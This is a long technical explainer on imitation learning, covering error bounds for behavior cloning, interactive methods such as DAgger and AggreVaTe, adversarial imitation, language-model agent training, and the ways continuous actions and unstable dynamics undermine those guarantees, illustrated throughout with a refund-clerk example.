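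Run-level disagreement gives too loose a bound for a random demonstrator. The proof instead sums, over a run, how much worse each action is than the demonstrator's average choice. This sum has mean zero and variance σ² when the demonstrator acts, and its mean equals the imitation gap when the imitator acts. If the two distributions over runs are close, the means can be far apart only if the sum takes very large values. To prevent this, the proof stops adding once the sum passes a threshold that depends on R but not on T.

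The variance σ² is at most the variance of the demonstrator's total cost, which is at most R², so if R stays fixed, the guarantee for a shared policy still does not depend on T. If the cost can be 1 at every step, σ² can be as large as T², and a useful guarantee may require on the order of T² runs even with a shared policy. A demonstrator like the second clerk causes this. If no single action changes the expected remaining cost by more than a fixed amount, σ² and the number of runs needed grow only in proportion to T.

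A matching lower bound shows that the square root is unavoidable. For any learner there is a case with two candidate policies in which the gap is at least of order √(σ²/n) with probability at least 1/8. This is consistent with the 1/N rate that Rajaraman and colleagues obtained for random demonstrators, which applies to the gap averaged over all the training sets that might have been recorded, in environments with a small number of states and actions. If an imitator overuses a low-reward action after one training set and underuses it after another, the gaps cancel in the average, but this does not help a user who has only one training set.

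### A lower limit that queries do not remove

A better analysis can also achieve only so much for deterministic demonstrators. Foster and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee an expected gap below order T/n in every environment, even when the same policy applies at every step and there are only two candidate policies.

A version of their construction with round numbers shows why. One session in n involves a rare kind of customer, who stays for the whole session. Two candidate clerks behave identically with everyone else but choose opposite actions with this customer, and the wrong action costs 1 at every step. The probability that none of the n recorded sessions includes the rare customer is about 0.37. In that case the learner has to guess, and it is wrong half the time on average. Its expected gap is therefore at least 0.37 × ½ × T/n, or about 0.18 × T/n. For the refund policy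 with 10,000 sessions, that is 0.0018. The bound of 1.6 has the right dependence on T and n, but its constants and log term put it far above this lower bound.

Asking the clerk questions during training doesn't help, because the learner cannot make the rare customer appear. It also doesn't help that mistakes here are easy to recover from, each adding only 1 to the learner's loss. In a related construction, the same limit holds up to a logarithmic factor if we count only the sessions in which the learner asks at least one question.

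The result rules out a method that is better for every set of policies, but not gains in particular cases. With a separate policy for each step, a log-loss variant of DAgger has a smaller bound than behavior cloning whenever the recovery cost is less than R. Foster and colleagues also construct a case in which deliberate exploration helps. Suppose the refund system contained a test account that the clerk never opens in ordinary work, and the clerk's response would reveal which of two rules the clerk follows. A learner that opened the account and asked the clerk what to do would need only one answer to identify the rule, but recorded sessions would never show that answer. They concede that their example is somewhat contrived.

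### Tests in simulated tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the theory in four simulated tasks. In each, the demonstrator was a neural network, and the imitator was a network of the same design with fresh random weights, so it could in principle represent the demonstrator. They scaled rewards so that the demonstrator's average total was at most 1 at every horizon. On that scale, a gap proportional to T appears as a flat line, and a gap proportional to T² would rise tenfold between 50 and 500 steps.

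In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints. The demonstrator was a small network trained by reinforcement learning, made deterministic by always playing the mean of its action distribution. In BeamRider, an Atari game with nine possible actions, the demonstrator was a publicly available network that always took its most probable action. For horizons from 50 to 500 steps, the scaled gap in Walker2d hardly depended on the horizon. In BeamRider it shrank slightly as runs grew longer. Foster and colleagues conjecture that this is because longer runs contain more decisions to learn from.

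In the other two tasks, the gap grew with the horizon. It rose slightly in a driving game, where the learner had to steer around obstacles to a goal. In the language task, a small GPT-2-type transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. A valid string earned 1 and any other string 0. The gap clearly grew with the number of symbols left to write, even though a transformer uses the same weights at every step.

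Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator, which had to be more complex to close longer strings. They estimated its complexity by the logarithm of the product of the sizes of the network's weight matrices. This estimate rose with the horizon in the bracket task and much less in the driving game. The result fits their theory, in which the log term may grow with T even for a shared policy. However, the estimate is rough, and they did not vary complexity independently of length.

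The experiments also compared log loss with squared error, an older choice for imitation. The two performed about equally in Walker2d and in the driving game, so these experiments don't show that log loss leads to better final performance. But log loss was a better indicator of reward during a Walker2d training run on 500 recorded trajectories of 500 steps each. Lower log loss on held-out data corresponded closely to higher reward, whereas policies with nearly the same held-out squared error earned quite different rewards.

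These were favorable conditions, since nobody knows a network design that can represent a human clerk's policy. The Walker2d result also tests the theorem only loosely. Joint forces are continuous, and two policies that choose 0.500 and 0.501 count as disagreeing at every step in the proof, however similar their gaits are. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies log loss after rounding such actions to a finite set, and one of its methods needs a further assumption about the model of the environment.

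For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new word is an action. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, R is 1, and the guarantee depends on the length of the text only through the Hellinger distance. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that the errors of next-word prediction must compound over long texts. Foster and colleagues expect that the compounding seen in practice may come from network design, data or optimization problems that make it hard to keep the distance small, rather than from next-word prediction itself. The theorem supports their view only if training does make the distance small.

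### Before using this bound instead of T²ε

The T²ε bound accepts any policy, wherever it came from, as long as someone has measured ε. The bound of 8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n asks for more:

- The records must be complete, independent runs by the demonstrator. Ten thousand decisions from 100 sessions count as n = 100.
- One policy must serve all steps, and the set of candidates must not have to grow as runs get longer.
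- The set must contain the demonstrator's policy. Where it doesn't, a bound quoted in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the Hellinger distance to the nearest candidate and shrinks only as 1/√n.
- Training must come close to the lowest possible log loss, with the shortfall measured per run.
- The demonstrator must be deterministic, or the user must accept the slower rate and estimate σ².

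The size of the candidate set is the hardest item for a neural network. A network with a million 16-bit weights has up to 2^16,000,000 settings, and the logarithm of that number is about 11 million. With 10,000 runs, the bound would be in the hundreds of thousands. Foster and colleagues have a version for infinite sets that counts policies as one if they give nearly the same probabilities. It works well for simple families. For linear models with d parameters, for example, the log term is roughly d times a logarithm. For large networks, nobody has a count small enough to use.

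A user can avoid the count by estimating ρ from complete held-out runs, as in the earlier test that counted sessions with a disagreement. Log loss extends that test to imitators that choose partly at random. If the total log loss on a run is ℓ, the imitator would have reproduced every action in it with probability e^(−ℓ), so the average of 1 − e^(−ℓ) over held-out runs estimates ρ. If that average is 0.01 over 10,000 held-out sessions, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, puts ρ below about 0.022 at 95% confidence, so the gap is at most 2.2.

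Since 1 − e^(−ℓ) is at most ℓ, the average log loss per run is an upper bound on ρ. Training software often reports the loss per step instead. A loss of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.1 over 100 steps, which gives a bound of 10 on the gap. *Physical AI* warns that low validation loss does not guarantee success at the task and recommends also running the policy on complete tasks.

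## Deciding whether to query the demonstrator during training

Recorded runs contain little about how to correct mistakes that the demonstrator never makes. A learner can find this out by acting and asking the demonstrator what to do in the states its own mistakes lead to. These queries take up the demonstrator's time, and the unfinished policy needs somewhere to act where its mistakes do no harm. Whether querying is worthwhile depends largely on how easily the demonstrator could recover from a wrong action.

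### DAgger

The standard method for training with queries is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011:

1. Train a first policy on recorded runs by the demonstrator.
2. Let the current policy act for some runs and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action it would take in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far and train a new policy on everything.
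5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of rounds, then keep the policy that agrees best with the demonstrator on its own runs.

The clerk's answers in step 3 don't change the run. If the imitator sends a refund to the wrong account, the clerk notes what the right action would have been, but the payment still goes out and the next question is about the resulting dispute.

In step 2, the demonstrator can also make each decision with some probability, which falls toward zero over the rounds. This keeps the data from filling up with states that early policies may reach but better ones never will.

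### Swapping one decision at a time

The guarantee depends on the recovery cost, u, which is the most that one wrong action adds to total cost if the demonstrator makes every decision afterwards. If a clerk who took over after the misdirected refund could sort it out at an extra cost of 5, and no other mistake is more expensive to repair, then u is 5. The bound is

imitation gap ≤ u × T × ε

Here ε is the rate at which the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator on the states the imitator itself visits. The proof compares a series of hybrid runs. In hybrid t, the imitator makes the first t decisions and the demonstrator makes the rest, so hybrid 0 is a run by the demonstrator and hybrid T is a run by the imitator.

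1. The imitation gap is the sum of the T differences in expected cost between each hybrid and the one before it.
2. In hybrids t and t − 1, the imitator makes the first t − 1 decisions. Both therefore arrive at step t with the same distribution over states, which is the imitator's own.
3. Only decision t has a different author, since the demonstrator finishes both runs. If the two would choose the same action, the swap costs nothing. If they differ, it adds at most u.
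4. The difference is therefore at most u times the chance of a disagreement at step t on the imitator's states. These chances add up to Tε, so the gap is at most uTε.

For the refund policy with u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the gap is at most 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5, so the ceiling on the imitator's expected cost falls from 12 to 2.5. This holds only if ε is 0.001 on the states the policy itself reaches, including any disputes it causes, and not just on those the clerk reaches.

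The two roads from earlier show what u adds. On the flat verge, a demonstrator who took over would steer straight back, so u is 1 and the bound is 0.1, close to how much worse the imitator actually does than the demonstrator. On the steep road, even the demonstrator can't get back, so u is 100 and the bound is about 9.5. The recorded demonstrations were identical for both roads, so they don't contain the information that u provides.

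If u is close to T, the bound is no better than T²ε. Querying the demonstrator also doesn't improve the bound for harm that nobody can undo. The misplaced address has a cost of 1 if it ever happens, so u and R are both 1, and uTε equals the R × Tε available from recorded runs. Ross and colleagues note that u stays small when the demonstrator can get back to its usual states within a few steps. For example, if the extra cost of a mistake starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth at every step after the demonstrator takes over, it adds up to at most 10, however long the run.

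A user can estimate recovery costs by having the clerk take over after some of the imitator's mistakes. The largest cost in such a sample may still be below u, because u is a maximum over every action in every state the imitator can reach. Step 3 of the proof replaces each mistake's cost with this maximum, but it would also work with the average. If 98% of mistakes have a recovery cost of 1 and 2% have a cost of 100, the average is about 3 and the gap is about 0.3, whereas using the maximum shows only that the gap is at most 10.

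With u = 5, keeping the gap to at most 1 requires ε ≤ 0.002 on the imitator's states. Confirming this at 95% confidence takes about 1,500 answers from the clerk without a disagreement, each about a random step of a separate session run by the imitator. The T²ε bound needed 30,000 sampled steps for the same result. Retraining changes the policy and the states it reaches, so the user must repeat the measurement each time.

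### Why some policy in the sequence must be good

The uTε bound applies to any policy with a small ε on its own states, but its proof doesn't show that DAgger will find one. Each round's data comes from the states the current policy visits, and training on it produces a new policy that reaches somewhat different states. It isn't obvious that repeating this process leads to a policy with a small ε on the states it visits itself.

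Ross and colleagues answer with a result from online learning, which studies a learner that picks a policy each round and finds out only afterwards how it is scored. The scoring may change from round to round in any way, even to the learner's disadvantage. Regret is the learner's average error over all rounds minus the average error of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. A method is no-regret if its regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

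In DAgger, the score for round i is the error on the states that policy i reaches. By the definition of regret, and with no help from the demonstrator in step 2,

average error of the policies, each on its own states = ε_N + regret

where ε_N is the lowest error that any one policy in the class has on the states from all N rounds together. The smallest of several numbers can't exceed their average, so at least one policy in the sequence has an error of at most ε_N plus the regret on its own states. Putting this into the uTε bound gives

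imitation gap of the best policy ≤ u × T × (ε_N + regret)

Suppose that over 20 rounds the refund policies disagree with the clerk on 0.4% of their own decisions on average, while the best single policy in hindsight would have disagreed on 0.1%. The regret is the difference, 0.003, and with u = 5 the best of the policies produced in those rounds has a gap of at most 2. That policy could come from any round, so DAgger ends by comparing the policies.

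Retraining on all past data is a no-regret method if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Its regret then falls roughly as 1/N. After about uT rounds, or 500 in the example, regret adds only about 1 to the gap, ignoring constants and logarithms. A plain count of disagreements isn't convex, so engineers train on a smooth loss that is never smaller than the count, and ε_N refers to that loss. If the demonstrator also makes some decisions during data collection, the bound has an extra term. This term becomes negligible after about uT rounds if the demonstrator's share of the decisions shrinks by a constant factor each round.

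No amount of data removes ε_N. If no policy in the class does what the clerk would do in the states that imitators reach, a gap of up to uTε_N can remain. Those states include ones that only poor early policies reached, so ε_N can be high because the class handles some situations badly, even if a finished policy would avoid them.

The theorem also gives only a loose guarantee for any one policy. Sampling error adds √(2 log(1/δ)/M) to the error per step, where M is the total number of sessions across all rounds. With 10,000 sessions, this term is 0.024 at 95% confidence and adds about 12 to the bound on the gap. Reducing that 12 to 1 would take about 1.5 million sessions. The theorem explains why DAgger should work, but the 1,500 fresh answers give a far better estimate of how well a particular policy performs.

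### Earlier methods and a method that uses costs

In the 2010 paper that introduced the T²ε bound, Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two ways of training on the learner's own states. In the first, forward training, the learner fits a separate policy for each step. It trains the policy for step 1, uses it to reach step 2, and trains the next policy there. Each policy therefore learns from the states it will face. But a run of 1,000 decisions needs 1,000 policies trained in order, and there is no usable result until the last one is ready.

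SMILe avoids this by starting with the demonstrator making every decision and gradually replacing it with learned policies. Each round, it trains a new policy on the states that the current mixture reaches, then lets that policy make a small share of the decisions the demonstrator was making. The learner can stop at any round and drop the demonstrator's remaining share. In theory, the share given to each new policy should be of order 1/T², which requires about T² log T rounds, or 46,000 for T = 100, ignoring constants. The final policy is also a random mixture of policies, some worse than others.

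DAgger produces a single policy, but it counts every disagreement equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes a car near a cliff. If the car drives straight over the edge, the demonstrator's answer from then on is always "straight ahead", which is very easy to imitate. Over 100 steps, a policy that drives off at once has a disagreement rate of 1%, while one that makes two harmless steering errors has a rate of 2%, so a learner that minimizes disagreement would choose the policy that drives off the cliff. The uTε bound allows for this, since u is 100 here, but the training doesn't use u.

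Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), learns from costs:

1. Let the current policy act up to a random step.
2. Take some action there, for instance one picked at random.
3. Hand control to the demonstrator and record the total cost from that action to the end of the run.
4. Add the result to the data and train a policy to choose the actions with the lowest recorded costs.

After enough rounds, the gap is at most T times the average extra cost per decision that the best policy in the class cannot avoid. The bound has no separate term for recovery cost because the data already include it. For the refund policy, an average extra cost of 0.005 per decision gives a gap of at most 0.5, the same bound as 1 disagreement in 1,000 decisions at a cost of 5 each.

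In exchange, AggreVaTe requires someone to measure the cost. Part of imitation's appeal is that it covers harms nobody wrote down, and AggreVaTe loses this advantage for any harm the measured cost leaves out. Each AggreVaTe run also yields only one data point, whereas a DAgger run yields an answer from the demonstrator for every step.

The method can fail when the demonstrator is much better than any policy the learner can represent. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short, narrow road between cliffs and a longer, safe one. An expert driver gets through the narrow road quickly, so the recorded costs are lower for that road. A learner that can't steer precisely enough takes the narrow road and falls, even though it could have managed the longer one.

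### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on three tasks in 2011. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person supplied the correct steering for each image, and a linear controller learned to reproduce it from a shrunken image of the screen. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. Each round added one lap, about 1,000 data points. A policy trained only on the person's laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were nearly all alike and included few recoveries from mistakes. After 20 rounds, SMILe's policy still fell about twice per lap. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

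In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the imitators saw only features of the screen and recent moves. Levels averaged about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Before dying or running out of time, DAgger's policies covered about 2,980 units when the planner made no decisions after the first round, and 3,030 when its share of decisions halved each round. Ordinary supervised training did much worse and stopped improving with more data. Its Mario often got stuck against an obstacle because the planner always jumped well in advance, so the training data had no examples of getting free. Getting stuck may also explain the slight benefit of the planner's help, because without it the early rounds produced many records of Mario standing in one place.

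The third task was to read about 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time, using each guess as an input for the next. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trained with the program's own guesses, reached 85.5%. DAgger's gain of 1.9 points is small, as one would expect when a wrong letter affects only one part of the next input.

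These results are good evidence that queries can help, but the experimental conditions favored querying. The imitators were linear models, and the Mario planner used information that they never received, so no candidate policy could have matched the planner, although the guarantee for log-loss cloning assumes that one can. The supervised policies were trained with squared error in one game and a margin-based loss in the other, so the experiments don't show how well behavior cloning would have done with log loss and a more flexible model.

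### When queries still help

Foster and colleagues compared the two approaches for a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is among the candidates. Leaving out constants, their bound for log-loss cloning is R × log|Π|/n. Their bound for a version of DAgger that also trains on log loss is

u × (sum over the T steps of log(|Π_t| × T/δ)) / n

where |Π_t| is the number of different rules that the candidate policies contain for step t, and n is the number of runs with answers. The clerk with 500 distinct states and two actions in each shows when this is better. The table uses T = R = 100, u = 5, 10,000 sessions and 95% confidence:

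| | Log-loss cloning | Log-loss DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each step | 347 | 18 |
| One policy shared across steps | 3.5 | 18 |

With separate policies, the low recovery cost makes a large difference. Sharing one policy cuts the cloning bound by a factor of 100 but leaves the DAgger bound unchanged, so the DAgger bound is then smaller only if u is below about 1. These are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove that DAgger would do worse. But the limit of order T/n, which holds even with queries, rules out a method that gives a large improvement for every set of policies.

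Most modern imitators share one set of weights across steps, so there has to be another reason to query the demonstrator. In practice, the most likely reason is a mismatch between the demonstrator and the candidate policies. When every candidate makes some mistakes, more recordings won't remove them, and performance depends on how the policy behaves after making them. Foster and colleagues leave a full analysis of this case open, partly because different ways of measuring the mismatch lead to different dependence on the horizon.

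They do construct a two-step task in which part of the demonstrator's behavior is hard to copy and doesn't need copying. For example, a clerk might open each conversation in one of a huge number of ways, following a complicated random pattern, and then take a simple step that corrects any opening. A learner with only recordings has to reproduce the openings, because it has no evidence about what to do after a wrong one, and the number of recordings it needs grows with the complexity of the openings. If the learner can query the clerk, it can open badly and ask how to continue, so it needs only a handful of sessions.

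In a similar task, AggreVaTe succeeds quickly and DAgger does not, because the learner needs to know the cost of each action, not just which action the demonstrator would take. Adding those costs to the recorded runs wouldn't help, because the learner needs them in states that the recordings don't reach. These examples and the test account described earlier are artificial, but they all involve states that a learner can visit and the demonstrator normally doesn't.

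### Acting without asking

If the demonstrator is no longer available, the learner may still be able to practice in the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward that would explain the recorded runs and trains a policy on it. Adversarial imitation, a closely related method, alternates between two opposing steps. It finds a reward on which the demonstrator's runs score better than the imitator's, then improves the policy on that reward, and repeats until no reward in the class it searches separates the two sets of runs by much. The resulting guarantee covers every reward in that class, but not rewards outside it.

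Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, work out how much data this takes. Their method also fits a model of the environment to the imitator's runs. In each round it plans with the most favorable model that the data haven't ruled out, which leads it to try actions whose results are uncertain. Let g be the target gap as a fraction of the range R, M the number of candidate rewards, and v the largest variance of the demonstrator's total reward under any of them, on a scale where the range is 1. Up to constants and logarithms, the method needs

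v × log M / g² + log M / g

demonstrations. Log-loss cloning of a deterministic demonstrator needs about log|Π|/g. For a gap of 1 in the refund example, g is 0.01. The clerk with 500 states has a log|Π| of 347, so cloning needs about 34,700 sessions. If there are 150 candidate rewards and a session's total cost has a standard deviation of 10, the adversarial method needs about 1,000. For a simpler clerk with a log|Π| of 20 and a standard deviation of 30, the order reverses, with 2,000 sessions for cloning and 5,000 for the adversarial method.

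The variance matters here even if the clerk is perfectly consistent, because an adversarial method compares the outcomes of runs and needs more runs when those outcomes depend heavily on chance. In addition to the demonstrations, the imitator must complete at least on the order of 1/g² practice runs, or 10,000 here, and more if the environment is hard to model. Unpredictable customers don't cause this problem for a cloning method, which only has to match actions.

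Li and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs on the order of v/g² demonstrations when outcomes are random. Their lower bound on practice runs includes a factor of e^(−n), where n is the number of demonstrations, so the part that grows as g shrinks becomes negligible once there are more than a few demonstrations. The bound therefore leaves open whether a learner with plenty of demonstrations needs that much practice.

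In three simulated walking and hopping tasks with 64 demonstrations each, practice helped a great deal. On Humanoid, the most complex body, the demonstrator scored 5,885, behavior cloning 343 and the new method 5,816. On Walker2d, the demonstrator scored 4,637, behavior cloning 2,697 and the new method 4,170. The scores are averages over three training runs per method, and a fall in simulation does no damage.

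A later paper, *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives a faster rate for a different quantity. It adds one penalty for moving away from a reference policy and another for large rewards. With K practice runs and n demonstrations, the gap on this penalized objective is at most of order 1/K + 1/n, even for demonstrators who act at random. The worst-case rate for the ordinary imitation gap with such demonstrators is 1/√n. The two results are compatible because a policy can do well on the penalized objective while the penalties keep it away from the demonstrator. Weakening the penalties reduces this bias but enlarges the constants in the bound. Zhou and colleagues note that their rates don't directly carry over to the objective without penalties. The number of practice runs in their theorem also includes a term that grows with the fifth power of the horizon.

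### Queries for language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task over many turns, for example by searching files, editing code and running tests. Its demonstrator is often a larger model, which, unlike a person, can answer a query at every turn without tiring. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) queried a larger model in this way to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to fix bugs in real software. The demonstrator was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family.

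At each turn, either the demonstrator's action or the imitator's was executed, chosen at random, and the demonstrator's share fell toward zero over training. The demonstrator also gave the action it would choose at every turn, and the imitator trained on those choices with log loss. In a variant modeled on AggreVaTe, the imitator acted alone until a random turn, and then the demonstrator finished the task. This variant collects runs the way AggreVaTe does but trains on actions instead of costs.

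All training tasks came from SWE-Gym, a collection of software problems with automatic tests. The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark, of which 466 of the 500 tasks would run:

| Training method | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning successful demonstrator runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
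| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the imitator chooses every action and is trained using the demonstrator's probabilities. The DAgger-style method beat distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger, and cloning by 4.4 and 6.4. With 466 tasks, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, so any single difference could be partly luck, but the DAgger-style method came first for both models. It also came first on 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks, although it led distillation by only one task for the 4B model.

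Li and colleagues also made a measurement that relates more directly to the theory. They let the 4B imitator work alone on 100 tasks and measured how far its word-by-word probabilities were from the demonstrator's in the states it reached, which is similar to measuring ε on the learner's own states. Under cloning, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, so the additional recordings made the policy a slightly worse match for the demonstrator in those states. With DAgger-style training, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

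The demonstrator's early help seems to matter too. After about 3,000 training samples, the DAgger-style 4B model solved 20% of a 100-task subset of the benchmark, compared with 13% for distillation. A weak imitator that works alone often gets stuck early, and the demonstrator then answers queries about hopeless attempts.

These results are consistent with the theory that favors log-loss cloning with shared weights. That theory assumes the imitator can represent the demonstrator, but a 4-billion-parameter model may be unable to represent a 30-billion-parameter one. The cloning baseline also kept only demonstrator runs that passed the tests, so it learned from a filtered version of the demonstrator. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of limited capacity and filtering from the benefit of seeing the imitator's own states.

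### Comparing the three kinds of access

In the table, n is the number of demonstrator runs or, when the learner queries the demonstrator, the number of runs the demonstrator has answered questions about. The bounds that depend on n leave out constants.

| Access | What it costs | What it requires | Bound on the imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs only | Demonstrations | A measured ε on the demonstrator's states | T²ε |
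| Recorded runs only, log loss | Demonstrations | A deterministic demonstrator among the candidates | R × log\|Π\|/n |
| Recorded runs and the environment | Demonstrations and K practice runs by unfinished policies | The true reward and a correct model of the environment among the candidates | R × (√(v log M/n) + log M/n), plus terms that shrink as 1/√K |
| Queries | Practice runs and an answer from the demonstrator at each step | A low recovery cost and a measured ε on the imitator's states | uTε |

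A sensible order for the refund policy is to train it using log loss to imitate the clerk, run it in a test system, and then ask the clerk what they would have done at 1,500 decisions sampled from the test sessions. If the policy disagrees with the clerk no more often in those sessions than in the clerk's own, further queries would correct little. If it disagrees much more often, the clerk can take over after some of the mistakes to show how hard they are to repair.

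DAgger helps most when the demonstrator can easily repair the policy's mistakes, because the demonstrator's answers then teach the policy how to recover. If even the demonstrator can't repair the damage, the policy has to avoid making the first mistake. Until that mistake, the policy is in states that also occur in the demonstrator's own work, so additional recordings are about as informative as queries and don't require letting an unfinished policy act.

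## Checking the conditions on which the bound rests

A low error on held-out demonstrations limits the imitation gap only if the learner can agree exactly with the demonstrator, sees what the demonstrator saw, and works in the same environment. For the gap to keep shrinking with more data, some candidate policy must also match the demonstrator. The held-out error can still be very low when one of these conditions fails.

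### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a learner will almost never match the demonstrator's angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which the demonstrator's action depends on a single number between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than that number does. From n exact samples, a learner can predict the action to within an error of order 1/n, but in the worst case its action still differs from the demonstrator's with probability 1, however large n is. The disagreement rate ε is then 1, and neither T²ε nor the log-loss bound is informative.

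The obvious alternative is to measure error as the distance between the two actions. This should work if a small error in an action has a small and fading effect on what follows, a property that control engineers call exponential stability. Suppose the same system runs twice, from slightly different starting states and with slightly different actions. It is exponentially stable if there are constants G ≥ 1 and λ < 1 such that, after t steps,

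distance between the two states ≤ G × λ^t × (distance at the start) + G × (sum over steps k = 1 to t of λ^(t−k) × difference between the actions at step k)

With G = 1 and λ = 0.9, a single action error of 0.01 moves the next state by at most 0.01, and ten steps later the effect is at most 0.0035. If there is an error of 0.01 at every step, the errors together move the state by at most 0.1.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this isn't enough. They construct a family of tasks in which the system is exponentially stable, both when left alone and under the demonstrator's control, and the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic. A learner can bring its total action error on the demonstrator's states down to some small value e. But for any method that learns only from recordings and returns a smooth deterministic policy, there is a task in the family where the imitation gap is at least of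 order

1.05^T × e

up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result also covers policies that add the same random noise in every state, and methods that know the true cost.

### How copying can destabilize a stable system

The proof uses two possible worlds that the recordings can't tell apart. Each has two state variables, d and v, and two controls, a and b. With the construction's free parameter set to 0.2, the equations are:

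| | Next d | Next v |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1.2d + 0.3v + a | 0.6v − 0.3d + b |
| World 2 | −0.95d + 0.3v + a | 0.6v + b |

With no control input, the state settles to zero in both worlds. In world 1, a positive d pushes v down, and the negative v then reduces d.

In both worlds, the demonstrator sets a to −0.3v plus a correction for d. The −0.3v term cancels the effect of v on d. The correction is −1.2d in world 1 and +0.95d in world 2, and each returns d to zero in a single step in its own world. But d is already zero in the recordings of this part of the task, so they don't show the correction.

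An imitator that copies −0.3v removes the pull that kept world 1 stable, and it has to guess the correction. If it adds k × d, every step multiplies d by 1.2 + k in world 1 and by −0.95 + k in world 2. The best compromise is k = −0.125, which makes d grow by 7.5% per step in both worlds. Any other k makes d grow faster in one of them. At 7.5% per step, an initial error of 0.0001 grows to 0.14 after 100 steps. The initial error comes from a separate part of the task, where the demonstrator's first action follows a curve that the learner can only approximate. The imitator would be safe if it left the controls alone, but it would then copy the demonstrator poorly on the recorded states.

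Smoothness matters because a smooth policy acts near zero almost as if it had a single fixed k. A policy that alternates between k = −1.2 and k = +0.95 avoids this problem. One of these corrections removes d completely, and the other multiplies it by 2.15 at most once before then. Simchowitz and colleagues describe this strategy, and one that picks between the corrections at random, for a simpler system. They suggest that this may be one reason diffusion policies, which generate actions through a randomized process, work well in robotics even when the demonstrator is deterministic.

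In their simulations of the hard system, behavior cloning's held-out loss kept falling during training for runs of 32 steps, while the cost of its own runs rose. Random controls did better than every learned policy because the system returns to rest by itself. These simulations show what the failure looks like, but not how common it is, because the system was designed to be hard. The proof also requires that the learner not know the dynamics. An engineer who knows them can, in principle, consider only policies that keep the system stable.

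If the system is unstable when left alone, the lower bound on the gap is larger. For any method that learns only from the demonstrator's ordinary runs, the gap can then be of order 2^T × e, or about a million times e after twenty steps, up to a constant cap. Random policies and policies with memory don't help, provided the state has enough dimensions.

### Chunks, noise and rounding

A policy with action chunking looks at the state, chooses a sequence of actions, and carries it out before looking again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that this can prevent exponential growth in error. They measure error as the squared distance between the imitator's run and the demonstrator's, capped at 1 per step. With long enough chunks, this error is at most a constant independent of T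 times the squared action error on the demonstrator's states.

The proof requires a system that is exponentially stable when left alone, so that errors fade while the policy isn't reacting to them. World 1 shows why the chunks need a minimum length, because a displacement in d first grows to about 1.6 times its original size and falls below its original size only after 19 steps. The policy's chunks must also match what a stable policy would do in some stable model of the environment, even if that model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation, since ordinary training doesn't enforce it.

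In their experiments on a simulated tool-hanging task, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, but predicting long sequences and carrying out only the first action did not. The robot had a low-level controller that moved its hand to the requested position, which made the system stable from the policy's point of view. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task without such a controller, chunking was disastrous.

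For systems that are unstable when left alone, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead:

1. Record about half the runs as usual.
2. In the other half, add random noise to each action before it takes effect.
3. Record the action the demonstrator intended, without the noise.
4. Train on all the runs by ordinary behavior cloning.

In the two-world example, noise would move d away from zero, so the recordings would contain the demonstrator's correction. The theorem requires smooth dynamics, smooth policies and a demonstrator that keeps the system stable. Under these conditions, the squared distance is at most of order T/σ² times the squared action error on the mixed data, where σ is the size of the noise. Larger noise tightens the bound, up to a limit set by how smooth the system is.

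Both halves of the data are necessary. Noise changes the demonstrator's path, so a policy trained only on noisy runs can keep an error of order σ⁴ however many runs it learns from. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones made policies fail badly in HalfCheetah at high noise. Policies trained with the correct recipe performed about as well as those trained with DAgger, although the demonstrator never saw the imitator act. Adding noise means deliberately making a demonstrator's actions slightly wrong, which is easy in a simulator but hard to justify in surgery.

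Engineers can also round each action to one of a finite set of values, which makes exact agreement possible again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* gives a bound for log-loss training on rounded actions. If b is the rounding error, and the demonstrator acts partly at random, the gap is at most of order

T × √(log|Π|/n) + T² × b

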